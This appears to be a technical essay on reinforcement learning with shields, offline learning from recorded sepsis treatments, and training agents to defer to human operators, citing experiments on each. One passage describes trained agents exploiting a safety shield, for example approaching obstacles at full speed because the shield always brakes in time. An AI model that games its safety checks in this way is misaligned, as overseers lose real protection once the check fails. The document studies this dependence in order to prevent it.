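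The classifier keeps the mask-trained agent from failing once the mask is removed, but in Craftax its result of 43.2 is no better than the 43.9 of agents that never had a mask. Developers gain steadier training and an explicit list of predicted valid actions, which they can inspect and correct. However, they need true validity labels for every training state, which the researchers had because they wrote the validity rules by hand from the game's logic.

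Classifier errors could matter more outside a game. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy, but if errors were independent across the 43 actions, about a third of states would still have at least one action wrongly marked. In Craftax, the mask also removed steps into lava. If the classifier wrongly marks such a step as valid, the agent can take a step it has never taken and has not learned to avoid.

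### Two kinds of shield

Shields usually rest on a model of what could go wrong. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard calculation. The risk of action a in state s is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) × (lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′)

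Developers choose a threshold, such as 0.05, and the shield treats any action with a higher risk as unsafe.

A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so it functions as a mask for the learning algorithm. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, it leaves only those with the lowest risk. A *post-shield* checks the action after the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action with the highest estimated value.

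Suppose a cyclist is behind the delivery vehicle and "reverse" is too risky. A pre-shield prevents the agent from choosing "reverse", while a post-shield that always brakes lets the agent choose it but makes the vehicle brake instead. A pre-shield therefore changes which actions are available, and a post-shield changes what some actions do. If developers remove the pre-shield after training, the agent can choose "reverse" in a situation where it never could during training. If they remove the post-shield, "reverse" makes the vehicle back up in a situation where it used to make the vehicle brake.

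What the agent learns under a post-shield also depends on which action the software records. With the earlier values of −4 for braking and −30 for reversing, if the software records the action the agent *chose*, each attempt to reverse appears to earn −4, so "reverse" looks exactly as good as "brake hard". If it records the action the vehicle *executed*, the estimate for braking becomes more accurate, but the estimate for "reverse" stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, a greedy agent tries to reverse every time and the shield brakes every time. The agent doesn't learn that reversing is worth −30 in either case.

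A small penalty for each intervention seems to fix this. If the software records the agent's chosen actions and subtracts 1 whenever the shield intervenes, "reverse" appears to earn −5 and the agent learns to brake. The agent still doesn't learn how bad reversing is, but the penalty discourages it from trying.

### Why learning algorithms respond differently

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, formalized this situation as a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It extends the usual model with a rule that determines which action is executed, given the state and the agent's policy. They found that some common algorithms ignore the modifications, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward.

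For example, a delivery vehicle at a junction might choose between the main road, worth 3, and a narrow lane. In the lane, continuing is worth 5 and braking is worth 1, but a post-shield replaces "continue" with "brake hard" nine times out of ten. The software records executed actions, so the vehicle eventually learns both values correctly.

Q-learning values the lane at 5, the value of the best action there, so it sends the vehicle into the lane. Because of the shield, the vehicle earns only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 there on average, but Q-learning's formula ignores the shield. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, can instead use the action actually executed next, so it values the lane at 1.4 and keeps the vehicle on the main road. If developers later remove the shield, the Q-learning vehicle already has the right policy, while the Sarsa vehicle continues to avoid the lane unnecessarily.

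An algorithm that records the agent's chosen action, even when the shield overrides it, treats the shield as part of the environment. It learns to avoid interventions that reduce reward, but it can also learn to rely on interventions that increase it. For example, a vehicle may score very well in training by approaching obstacles at full speed because the shield always brakes in time.

### Agents that came to depend on a shield

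In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens. They trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds each, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The run-time assurance worked as a post-shield. After training, they ran every agent 100 times with the shield and 100 times without.

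Agents depended most clearly on the shield in two-dimensional docking, where the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. These agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method, and a shield that switched to a backup controller when it predicted that the agent's action would leave no safe way out. Agents that received no penalty for interventions docked in 92% of runs with the shield and 34% without it. The gap was smaller for agents that were penalised, which docked in 73% of runs with the shield and 46% without it.

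In the other two tasks, the same shield design caused no comparable drop in PPO agents that learned from the actions they had chosen. Those agents kept the pendulum up every time, with or without the shield. In three-dimensional docking, those with the penalty docked in 89% of runs with the shield and 92% without it. Even in the two-dimensional task, only some of the ten seeds led to dependence. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always carries a risk of dependence, but that chance partly determines whether a given agent develops it. Because agents trained the same way may behave differently, developers would have to test each one without its shield.

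The success rate alone can also miss unsafe behaviour. In another two-dimensional configuration, agents trained without a penalty docked almost as often without the shield (83% of runs) as with it (85%). But without the shield, they broke a safety limit about 155 times per run, in runs that averaged 230 steps. The shield was not the main cause, because agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty broke the limits about 132 times in 261 steps. Agents trained with a penalty for interventions broke them about once per run. In this task, the reward affected safe behaviour more than the shield did.

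Hamilton and colleagues also varied what the software recorded. When PPO agents learned from the executed action in place of the chosen one, they never docked in that second configuration, even with the shield on. In the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the shield, which intervened about 28 times per run, and for only about 65 steps without it. PPO learns from samples of its own policy, and a replaced action is not such a sample, which may explain the failure. Agents that used SAC, an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, balanced the pendulum equally well with and without the shield under the same recording method. (SAC agents hardly ever docked under any configuration, so the comparison rests on the pendulum alone.)

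*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) found a similar loss with a pre-shield. The agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake loses if it crashes into itself or its rival. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a crash over the next 15 steps and blocked the corridors that were too dangerous. Some agents, with either a strict shield threshold of 0.01 or a lenient one of 0.5, also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. In the final test, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

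| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had also trained without one did best. Penalties helped the shielded agents, but not enough to match it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalties may be responsible. The shielded agents were penalised for moves that *could* lead to a crash several steps later, while the unshielded agent was penalised at the crash itself. Another possible reason is that an agent always kept out of dangerous situations never practises escaping them, so a single bad choice in deployment puts it in situations it has not seen before. Each row seems to describe a single trained agent, so the order of the three shielded agents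 means little, but the gap of about 100 wins or more between them and the unshielded agent is harder to dismiss.

### Fading the shield out

A shield can be withdrawn abruptly or gradually during training. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents moved through six small grid worlds without being able to observe their exact situation. In one, an agent had to reach a door before a faster robot caught it. A pre-shield blocked every action that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off or began to apply it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0.

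The counts below are averages over the six worlds, and an agent could violate the safety rules at most once per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| suddenly off | 1,867 | 502 |
| gradually off | 27 | 5 |

Gradually withdrawing the shield works because the agent experiences the consequences of dangerous actions a few at a time, while the shield still blocks most of them. If the shield is active with probability 0.95, an average of one in 20 dangerous choices gets through, and the agent immediately receives the true negative reward for that action. If the shield is removed suddenly, an agent that still makes many dangerous choices faces all of their consequences at once.

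The 27 violations were harmless in a simulator, but on a road they would be accidents, and the five that remained after learning show that the agents didn't copy the shield perfectly. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield mainly when it is too cautious and entering some of the states it forbids would be undesirable but not safety-critical. They tested small grid worlds, and the counts come from one learning algorithm, so the ratio between 1,867 and 27 may not carry over to a vehicle. The method also requires a simulator that reproduces the real effects of the action the shield had blocked. If the delivery vehicle's shield were faded out in a simulator without cyclists, the vehicle would learn that reversing is safe.

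### Keeping the shield on

Developers who use shields can avoid this mismatch by leaving the shield on in deployment. If the same pre-shield runs in training and deployment, the agent can choose from the same actions in both, and if the same post-shield runs in both, each command has the same effect. In either case, it doesn't matter what the agent would do with an action it can never take.

The experiments support the reply. With a shield in place, each of the four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, and the agents of Carr and colleagues never violated the rules while their shield was on. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in deployment. Permanent shields have also become easier to build. Pranger and Könighofer argue that a lack of usable tools has kept shields out of ordinary reinforcement learning, and their software adds a shield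 to a standard training program with a few lines of code. But the match between training and deployment is then only as reliable as the shield, which can fail, rest on a wrong model or change after training.

The simplest failure would be a shield outage. In Snake, the agent that had trained without a shield won 43 fewer games in 1,000 when it played without one, and the other three won between 143 and 208 fewer. If outages affected 1% of games at random, the average loss would be at most about two wins per 1,000 games. But the shield's computing time suggests that outages would not be random. In Snake, looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. It also grows with the number of other moving agents. A shield that calculates risks on the spot is therefore most likely to be late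 in crowded, complicated scenes, where the vehicle needs it most.

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time and recommend their method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. A vehicle already moving towards an obstacle may have no such alternative. If the shield doesn't finish computing in time, the software must either execute an unchecked action, which amounts to removing the shield, or substitute a default such as braking, which changes the effect of the agent's command. Calculating all the risks in advance avoids the delay, but for a large environment it can take too long and need too much memory.

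A shield can also be wrong even if it runs without interruption, because it relies on a model of the environment. Carr and colleagues prove that if the shield only has to keep the agent out of forbidden states, the model must include every transition that can really happen, but it may also include impossible ones and have the wrong probabilities. If the shield must also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can't reach its goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible. If the model doesn't meet these requirements, the same guarantees are generally impossible.

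These conditions allow some error in the model's probabilities, but they don't allow the model to omit events that can happen. If it omits the possibility of a cyclist behind the vehicle, the shield will approve "reverse" even when one is there. The agent is unlikely to correct this mistake if its developers built the simulator and the shield from the same description of the street, because then there were no cyclists in training either. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer also needs a hand-written function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. If a new sensor makes that function report the wrong state, the shield will apply the rules for the wrong situation.

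Even with a correct model, a shield that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can approve every action an agent takes and still let it reach a state where all its options are dangerous. The shield then allows the least risky action, which may be one it has blocked almost everywhere else. The action sets in training and deployment match because the same rule applies in both, but the agent may have taken that action too rarely to have a useful estimate of its outcome.

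Later changes to the shield are easy to overlook because they don't change the agent. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of every action once and stores it separately from the threshold. Suppose reversing in a certain state has a risk of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.01 in training, the agent could never reverse there. If an engineer later raises the threshold to 0.05 because the vehicle stops too often, "reverse" becomes available with whatever value the network gives it, even though the agent never tried it there in training. The policy, vehicle and street haven't changed. Changing a post-shield's replacement from "brake hard" to the safe action with the highest estimated value has a similar effect, and may also rely on estimates that training never tested.

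Even when a deployed system keeps its shield, these weaknesses are reasons to make the agent less dependent on it. Where training takes place in a simulator and accidents do no harm, the Snake results suggest training without the shield and adding it afterwards. The agent trained this way won 913 games once it had a shield, about as many as the agents that had trained with one, and it lost the least when the shield was gone. Adding a shield after training also changes the available actions, which could hurt an agent whose plans relied on the blocked ones, although it did not hurt this agent. Where the agent has to learn on real equipment, Hamilton and colleagues found that a shield with a penalty for each intervention was the most effective choice. Testing every agent with and without the shield, as they did, would show how much protection is left if the shield fails.

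## Learning from recorded decisions that left some options untried

Some agents cannot practise, even with a shield. No hospital would let a program try out drug doses on patients, but hospitals keep records of what doctors gave and how the patients fared. *Offline reinforcement learning*, or batch reinforcement learning, means learning a policy from recorded decisions without trying any new ones. Each record contains a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state.

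The software may list 25 treatments for every patient, but if doctors gave only three of them to patients in a certain condition, the agent can learn the effects of only those three in that condition. In practice, A_train(s) consists of the actions past decision-makers took in state s. The other 22 treatments are missing actions, even though the formal list is the same in training and deployment.

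### Why untried actions look attractive

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, examine what happens when Q-learning runs on a fixed set of records. The update is the usual one, slightly rearranged:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ all come from the records, but the maximum is taken over every action a′ on the list, including those that nobody ever took in s′. The estimates for those actions are as arbitrary as the delivery vehicle's untrained output for "reverse".

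Suppose the records contain two doses for state s′, and the agent has correctly learned that they are worth 60 and 50. Nobody gave a third dose in s′. Its true value is 20, but the network's output for it is 90. If r is 0 and γ is 1, the update moves the value of the preceding action towards 90 instead of 60, the value of the best recorded dose. This makes the preceding action's estimate wrong even if that action appears in the records thousands of times. Later updates carry the error further back. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*.

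This can happen even if the network isn't optimistic on average. Suppose 20 untried doses are all worth 50, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 estimates are too low is less than one in a million, so the highest estimate is almost always 60. Overestimation becomes more likely as the number of untried options grows.

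An offline agent learns only from recorded decisions, so it can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when an agent stores its estimates in a table, Q-learning on fixed records finds the optimal values for a different problem from the real one. In that problem, every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the value the programmer initially assigned to that action.

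They also measured the damage on a simulated one-legged robot. One agent learned by moving the robot, and a second agent, using the same algorithm, learned from the first agent's records as they accumulated. Both trained on identical data for a million steps, but the second performed much worse in every trial. With records from an expert, the offline agent soon learned to take actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. The robot's commands are continuous, which makes full coverage impossible, but *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure in Atari video games, where the agent picks from a small set of commands. The existing offline algorithms it tested did worse than the policy that had produced the records.

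### What the records can support

A new policy π can only be judged from records if it keeps to choices that the earlier decision-makers might have made. Write π_b for the *behaviour policy*, the rule by which they chose. The *support condition* is that, in every state s the new policy can reach,

if π(a|s) > 0, then π_b(a|s) > 0.

This is a condition on probabilities, so it can hold even if the records don't contain the action. Doctors who give a certain dose to one patient in 10,000 may not have given it to any of the 5,000 in the database. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if actions have no random effects, a single record of each state–action pair the policy visits is enough to evaluate the policy exactly. Patients given the same dose can respond differently, so evaluating a medical policy takes many records of each pair and is never exact.

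Developers usually evaluate such a policy by reweighting past patients. Each patient's outcome counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to make the recorded decisions:

w = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state, each needs one decision, and the new policy always chooses dose A.

| How often doctors chose A | Weight of each patient who got A | Patients whose outcomes count |
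|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| never | none to weight | 0 |

In the third row, ten patients represent 1,000. If nine of them survived, the estimated survival rate is 90%, and one more death would lower it to 80%. In the last row, the records contain no outcomes for dose A, so reweighting can't evaluate the policy. A model could still predict the effect of dose A, but it would have to extrapolate from other doses or other patients.

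When treatment involves repeated decisions, the weights for each decision are multiplied together. Treatment lasting 72 hours, with a decision every four hours, involves 18 decisions. If the doctors' choice has a 50% chance of matching the new policy's at each decision, only one patient in 262,144 will have received the whole recommended course.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, soften the policy, which is the usual way to avoid zero weights. (Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection.) During evaluation, the policy makes its recommended choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise imitates the doctors. Softening keeps more patients in the calculation, but it can't supply missing outcomes. If a softened policy recommended a dose that no doctor had given in some state, every patient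 in that state would get the same factor of 0.1. With a single decision, the estimate would then equal the doctors' results, so the untried dose would look exactly as good as the doctors' treatment.

The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a helpful check because it measures how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate. It is 10 for the third row of the table. Sun and Tang scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the doctors' score was 94.09. On the validation data, Sun and Tang's candidate policies scored close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and the scores fell as it grew. A policy may therefore appear to save everyone just because very few recorded patients were treated as it recommends.

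### Keeping to recorded actions, and the cost

The most direct remedy for extrapolation error is to take the update's maximum over fewer actions. In the *batch-constrained* Q-learning of Fujimoto and colleagues, a′ must be an action recorded in s′. In the earlier example, this excludes the output of 90, so the target is 60. If actions have no random effects and the records consist of complete sequences, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, which is at least as good as the policy that produced the records.

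No two patients have exactly the same readings, so a medical version has to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each action for similar patients. It then masks every action whose estimated probability is below a threshold. Like the masks in the previous section, this one has to stay on in deployment.

The threshold is hard to set. If the records contain 10,000 similar cases, a 5% threshold excludes an action that doctors chose in 4% of them, even though there are 400 outcomes for it. A 0.1% threshold allows an action with only ten outcomes. A strict threshold makes the agent imitate the doctors, while a very loose one amounts to ordinary Q-learning, with the same errors.

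*Pessimistic* methods leave more actions available but lower the estimates of those with little data behind them. Fujimoto and colleagues use a mild form alongside their constraint. They train two networks and combine their estimates, with more weight on the lower one:

λ min(Q₁,Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁,Q₂)

Suppose the two networks value a familiar dose at 58 and 62, and an unfamiliar one at 30 and 90. Both pairs average 60. With λ = 0.75, the familiar dose scores 59 and the unfamiliar one 45, so the agent prefers the familiar dose. If both networks valued the unfamiliar dose at 90, there would be no penalty.

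In simulated robot tasks, the full method was the only one tested that always matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. But when the data came from an expert, plain imitation did better than the full method.

Both kinds of method give up value when the untried option is better. If the best recorded dose is worth 60 and an untried dose is worth 75, a constrained agent gives up 15 for every such patient. Only new evidence, such as a clinical trial, can distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the untried dose was worth 20. More computation on the same records cannot. For drug doses, giving up the 15 seems the right default, but it makes offline learning better suited to choosing among treatments on which doctors already differ than to finding one that none of them has used.

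### Sepsis treatment as 25 actions

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 from other American hospitals. They grouped the patients' readings into 750 states and the doses of each treatment into five levels, so the agent had 5 × 5 = 25 actions at each four-hour step.

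| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) | Fluid (mL per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | up to 0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

To address the support problem, Komorowski and colleagues restricted the agent to treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often and discarded transitions that appeared fewer than five times. Five is still a small number. At the Boston database's 90-day mortality of 18.9%, all five patients in a group would survive by chance about 35% of the time.

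The records also cover the 25 actions very unevenly. Twenty of them include a vasopressor, but patients in the test hospitals received one only 17% of the time, so those 20 actions averaged less than 1% of decisions each. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, so it recommended the actions with the least evidence more often than clinicians chose them.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the learned policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. The mortality result is weaker evidence than it seems, because patients who needed unusual doses may already have been sicker.

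### What coarse doses and time steps hide

Each dose level covers a range, but the AI Clinician recommends a single dose, the median of the range. An action can therefore have many records even if few patients received the recommended dose. The top vasopressor level is the most worrying. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) has a similar dose table, in which the top level runs from 0.45 to 1.005, with a median of 0.786. Jia and colleagues note that intensive-care doctors usually consider doses of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, high above 0.5 and rarely go beyond 1.0. If the lower end of the range helped a patient and the upper end harmed them, the agent couldn't learn this, because it has one value for the whole range.

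The time steps also group different treatments together. The AI Clinician records the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour period, so a litre of fluid given in 15 minutes is the same action as a litre spread evenly over four hours. Ten minutes of vasopressor at 0.3 is likewise the same action as four hours of it, although norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes and a doctor may adjust it many times in that period. The agent can represent only 25 courses of treatment in four hours, whereas hourly steps with the same 25 choices would allow 25⁴ = 390,625.

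Soon after publication, Jeter and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, among other things, such coarse steps may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang also cite a 2021 finding by Lu and colleagues that hourly steps significantly changed the learned policy. But finer steps reduce the effective sample size, because each additional decision adds another factor to the patient's weight. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with hourly ones. Coarse groups make the records look adequate partly because they hide distinctions for which the records contain too little data.

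Doctors also treat sepsis by removing the source of infection and supporting failing organs, but Komorowski and colleagues left these treatments off the list of actions because including them would have required a much larger dataset.

### A redesign after a safety analysis

Jia and colleagues started from a related agent, a deep Q-network with the same 25-action design and Boston database. A team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the planned clinical workflow and asked what could go wrong at each stage. One hazard they identified was a sudden change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

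They counted a change of more than 0.75 as large. In this dose table, the only changes that large are from no vasopressor to the top level or the reverse. They then looked for the largest single change in the treatment of each of 2,160 test patients.

| Policy | Patients with a large change |
|---|---|
| doctors | 60 (3%) |
| original agent | 756 (35%) |
| redesigned agent | 170 (8%) |

Developers can easily miss the original agent's fault if they check actions one at a time. The records contain many patients on no vasopressor and many on the top dose, so each action has support, but direct moves from one to the other were rare. Whether an action counts as familiar therefore depends on how much recent treatment the state description includes.

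In the redesign, Jia and colleagues added the relative change in dose to the state description and changed the training formula to penalize recommendations more than 0.75 above or below the previous dose. Together, these changes reduced the number of patients with a large dose change by 77.5%. The team judged the remaining rate close enough to clinical practice, although it is still nearly three times the doctors' rate.

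The dose levels also limit what the test can detect. A drop from the top level to the lowest non-zero one, which has a median of 0.04, is a change of 0.746. This counts as acceptable because it is just under the 0.75 threshold, but a patient seems unlikely to notice a difference of 0.004. The count also comes from past patients' records, so it measures how the agent's recommendations changed but not whether patients would have fared better.

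### Where the sepsis work stands

Recent research has kept most of the original design. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) observes that work on the problem has consistently used the same data and task definition. *medR* (2026) uses a newer version of the Boston database, with 7,501 patients after exclusions, but still sorts the doses into 25 actions. It trains its sepsis policy with batch-constrained Q-learning, so the constraint, at least, has become a common tool.

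Sun and Tang made what they believe is the first controlled comparison of time steps. They trained batch-constrained agents on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. To compare the agents on the same test data, they translated actions between step sizes, for example by repeating a four-hour action in each of four hourly steps. The agents with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and were the most stable overall, provided that training used a fixed estimate of what doctors would do.

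The advantage is small. On hourly test data, the two-hour agent scored 96.26 and the doctors scored 94.09, but the 95% confidence interval for the agent's score ran from 94.12 to 97.98. That score had an effective sample size of about 47, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays. The four-hour agent scored higher, at 97.58, but with an effective sample size of only 26. On four-hourly data, the agents with one-hour, two-hour and four-hour steps scored within 0.1 of one another.

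The results also depended on how the doctors' behaviour was estimated. When Sun and Tang replaced the fixed estimate with a neural network that learned alongside the agent, the agent scored below the doctors in 12 of 32 comparisons, up from 7. In an offline system, this estimate determines which actions the agent may consider, so an error in it changes the action set. Even the better policies distributed doses very differently from the doctors, which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical usefulness. They call for stronger clinical validation before any use on patients.

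A deployed system's actions would also differ in kind from those in the records, where an action is a dose that a patient received. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor proposes a dose, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. The agent's action is therefore advice, and its effect depends on how the doctor responds. Researchers have begun to study that response in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which builds on the AI Clinician, and in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026).

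An agent's recommendations can differ most from doctors' decisions when patients are near death. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the trained agents consistently recommended vasopressors for these patients. Doctors had given the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The patients may have been undertreated, but the doctors may also have decided that further treatment was futile. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn, since decisions about them no longer aimed at survival. An agent that can choose only among 25 dose combinations can set both drugs to zero, but it can't recommend changing the goal of treatment or leave the decision to the doctor.

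## When training leaves out the option to stop, abstain or hand over

Like the sepsis agents, many other trained agents have no hand-over action, such as leaving a decision to the doctor, mostly for practical reasons. Many training programs end the episode as soon as something goes wrong, which leaves no time for help to arrive. An operator is also hard to simulate, because developers need to know how long a person takes to answer and how often the answer is wrong. And the reward may give an agent no credit for stopping.

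In the CoinRun experiments of Kenton and colleagues, agents had six commands, all for moving, jumping or standing still. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 5. Falling into lava and running out of time both earned −5, although the researchers considered the first a catastrophe and the second an acceptable failure. Suppose an agent can either stand still until time runs out or attempt a jump that ends in lava 99 times out of 100 and otherwise reaches the coin. Without discounting, standing still earns −5 and jumping earns −4.9 on average, so an agent maximizing reward should jump.

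In the same team's small grid worlds, the goal earned 1, lava earned −1 and a timeout earned 0, so an agent does better to wait once the chance of ending in lava is above 50%. This threshold is a by-product of three round numbers and doesn't reflect how much risk anyone would accept.

### When to hand over

An agent should hand over when the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of handing over. Suppose a failure costs the delivery vehicle 100, a call to the operator costs 3, and passing the obstacle safely costs nothing. If the vehicle fails with probability p when it acts on its own, acting costs 100p on average. It should call when

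100p > 3, or p > 0.03.

At a 2% risk, the vehicle should continue, because the expected penalty for continuing is 2 and the penalty for calling is 3. At a 10% risk, the expected penalty for continuing rises to 10, so calling reduces it by 7. If the agent can call during training, with the true penalty applied, nobody has to program the 3% threshold. The agent learns that calling is worth −3 and continuing is worth −100p, where p is the risk, and chooses the higher value.

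The rule so far assumes that the operator never fails. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a more general rule, under which asking an expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. If the operator fails in 1% of cases, the total expected loss from a call is 3 + 1 = 4, and the threshold rises to 4%.

The probability p also has to account for later choices. If there is a 10% chance that the lane is blocked, the chance of failure is lower than 10% when the vehicle can creep forward for a better view and still call afterwards. Entering a lane with no radio signal gives up the option to call, which brings the chance of failure much closer to 10%.

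Discounting can change the threshold even when the listed costs stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure 20 steps away counts as about 36, while a call made now counts as the full 3, so the threshold becomes 8.4%. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, avoids discounting for this reason. Its agents receive a reward of 1 for solving a task, minus a fixed penalty for each consultation, and discounting the final reward would push them towards consulting later.

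### Help that is free, or always arrives

If calling costs nothing in training, the threshold is zero, and the vehicle learns to call whenever there is any risk. If it then meets 1,000 obstacles, each with a 1% risk of failure, calling every time costs 3,000, while acting alone would cost 1,000 on average.

A penalty on calls prevents this, but the other rewards matter too. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot to decide whether to ask the person it is helping a question. The robot earns 1 for correctly staying silent and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. Asking earns 1 − c if the question was necessary and −c if it wasn't, where c is the penalty for asking. The robot should therefore ask when the probability that a question is necessary exceeds (1 + c)/3. With c = 0.2, that threshold is 40%, which may suit a household helper but would be reckless for a vehicle near a cyclist. Lowering it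 to 3% would require a penalty of 38 instead of 1 for failing to ask.

If the simulated operator always solves the problem at once, the vehicle can learn the earlier mistake with narrow lanes, relying on help that may not come. Suppose a detour has a penalty of 5, and the vehicle always needs help to get out of the lane. In training, help has a penalty of 3 and never fails, so the vehicle learns to take the lane. On the road, help comes too late in 20% of cases, and each such failure has a penalty of 100. The expected penalty for taking the lane is then 3 + 0.2 × 100 = 23. The lane is worse than the detour whenever help comes too late in more than 2% of cases.

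A test that checked only whether the vehicle calls at the right moments would miss this mistake, because the vehicle makes it at the entrance to the lane.

Developers can instead make simulated help slow or unreliable. *EAPO* (2025) makes help increasingly unreliable for a language model that can consult an expert during training. At training step s, the model receives the expert's response with probability 1/s, so it gets every response at the first step and one in a hundred at the hundredth. Otherwise it continues as if the expert were unavailable. The aim is a model that no longer needs the expert. For a vehicle that will have an operator, this schedule would make help too rare, and the vehicle would eventually learn that calling is nearly useless. It would make more sense to end training with the delays and failures expected in use.

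### Calling in time

Even a well-priced call is useless if the agent recognises danger too late. In 2019, Kenton and colleagues tried to turn their accident predictions for CoinRun into a call for help. They combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five agents' value estimates into a single score,

U = αμ + βσ,

and compared it with a threshold to decide whether to request human intervention. Falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten, but an agent that has already jumped can't change course in mid-air, so such a late warning leaves a person nothing to do.

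Kenton and colleagues also wanted few false alarms, which waste people's time. How many are too many depends on the threshold rule and on how common danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of dangerous moments but also goes off in 10% of safe ones:

| Dangerous moments in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

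In the first row, 8.3% of alarms are real, which is above the vehicle's 3% threshold, so they are worth answering even though 11 out of 12 are false. In the second row, answering the same alarm does more harm than good. A developer who tunes the alarm in a simulator full of hazards could therefore deploy one that goes off far too often on streets with few hazards.

### Learning to defer

Researchers now often directly train systems to decide when to ask for help. In *learning to defer*, a system learns when to use its own prediction and when to pass the case to an expert, either a person or another model.

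Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue to this problem. A language model answers questions and can refer any of them to human experts, but referred questions may have to wait. The system should defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the *marginal cost of deferral*, which includes the delay that one more question causes. If the experts finish at most one question per step, with probability μ, and each waiting question costs c per step, then clearing a queue of b questions costs

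c × b(b + 1) / 2μ

on average. Applied to the delivery company, with c = 1 and μ = 0.5, clearing four waiting calls costs 20 and clearing five costs 30. The fifth vehicle's call therefore costs 3 + 10 = 13, and its threshold is 13% instead of 3%. In tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert finished each referral before the next question, but it was essential when the expert was slower.

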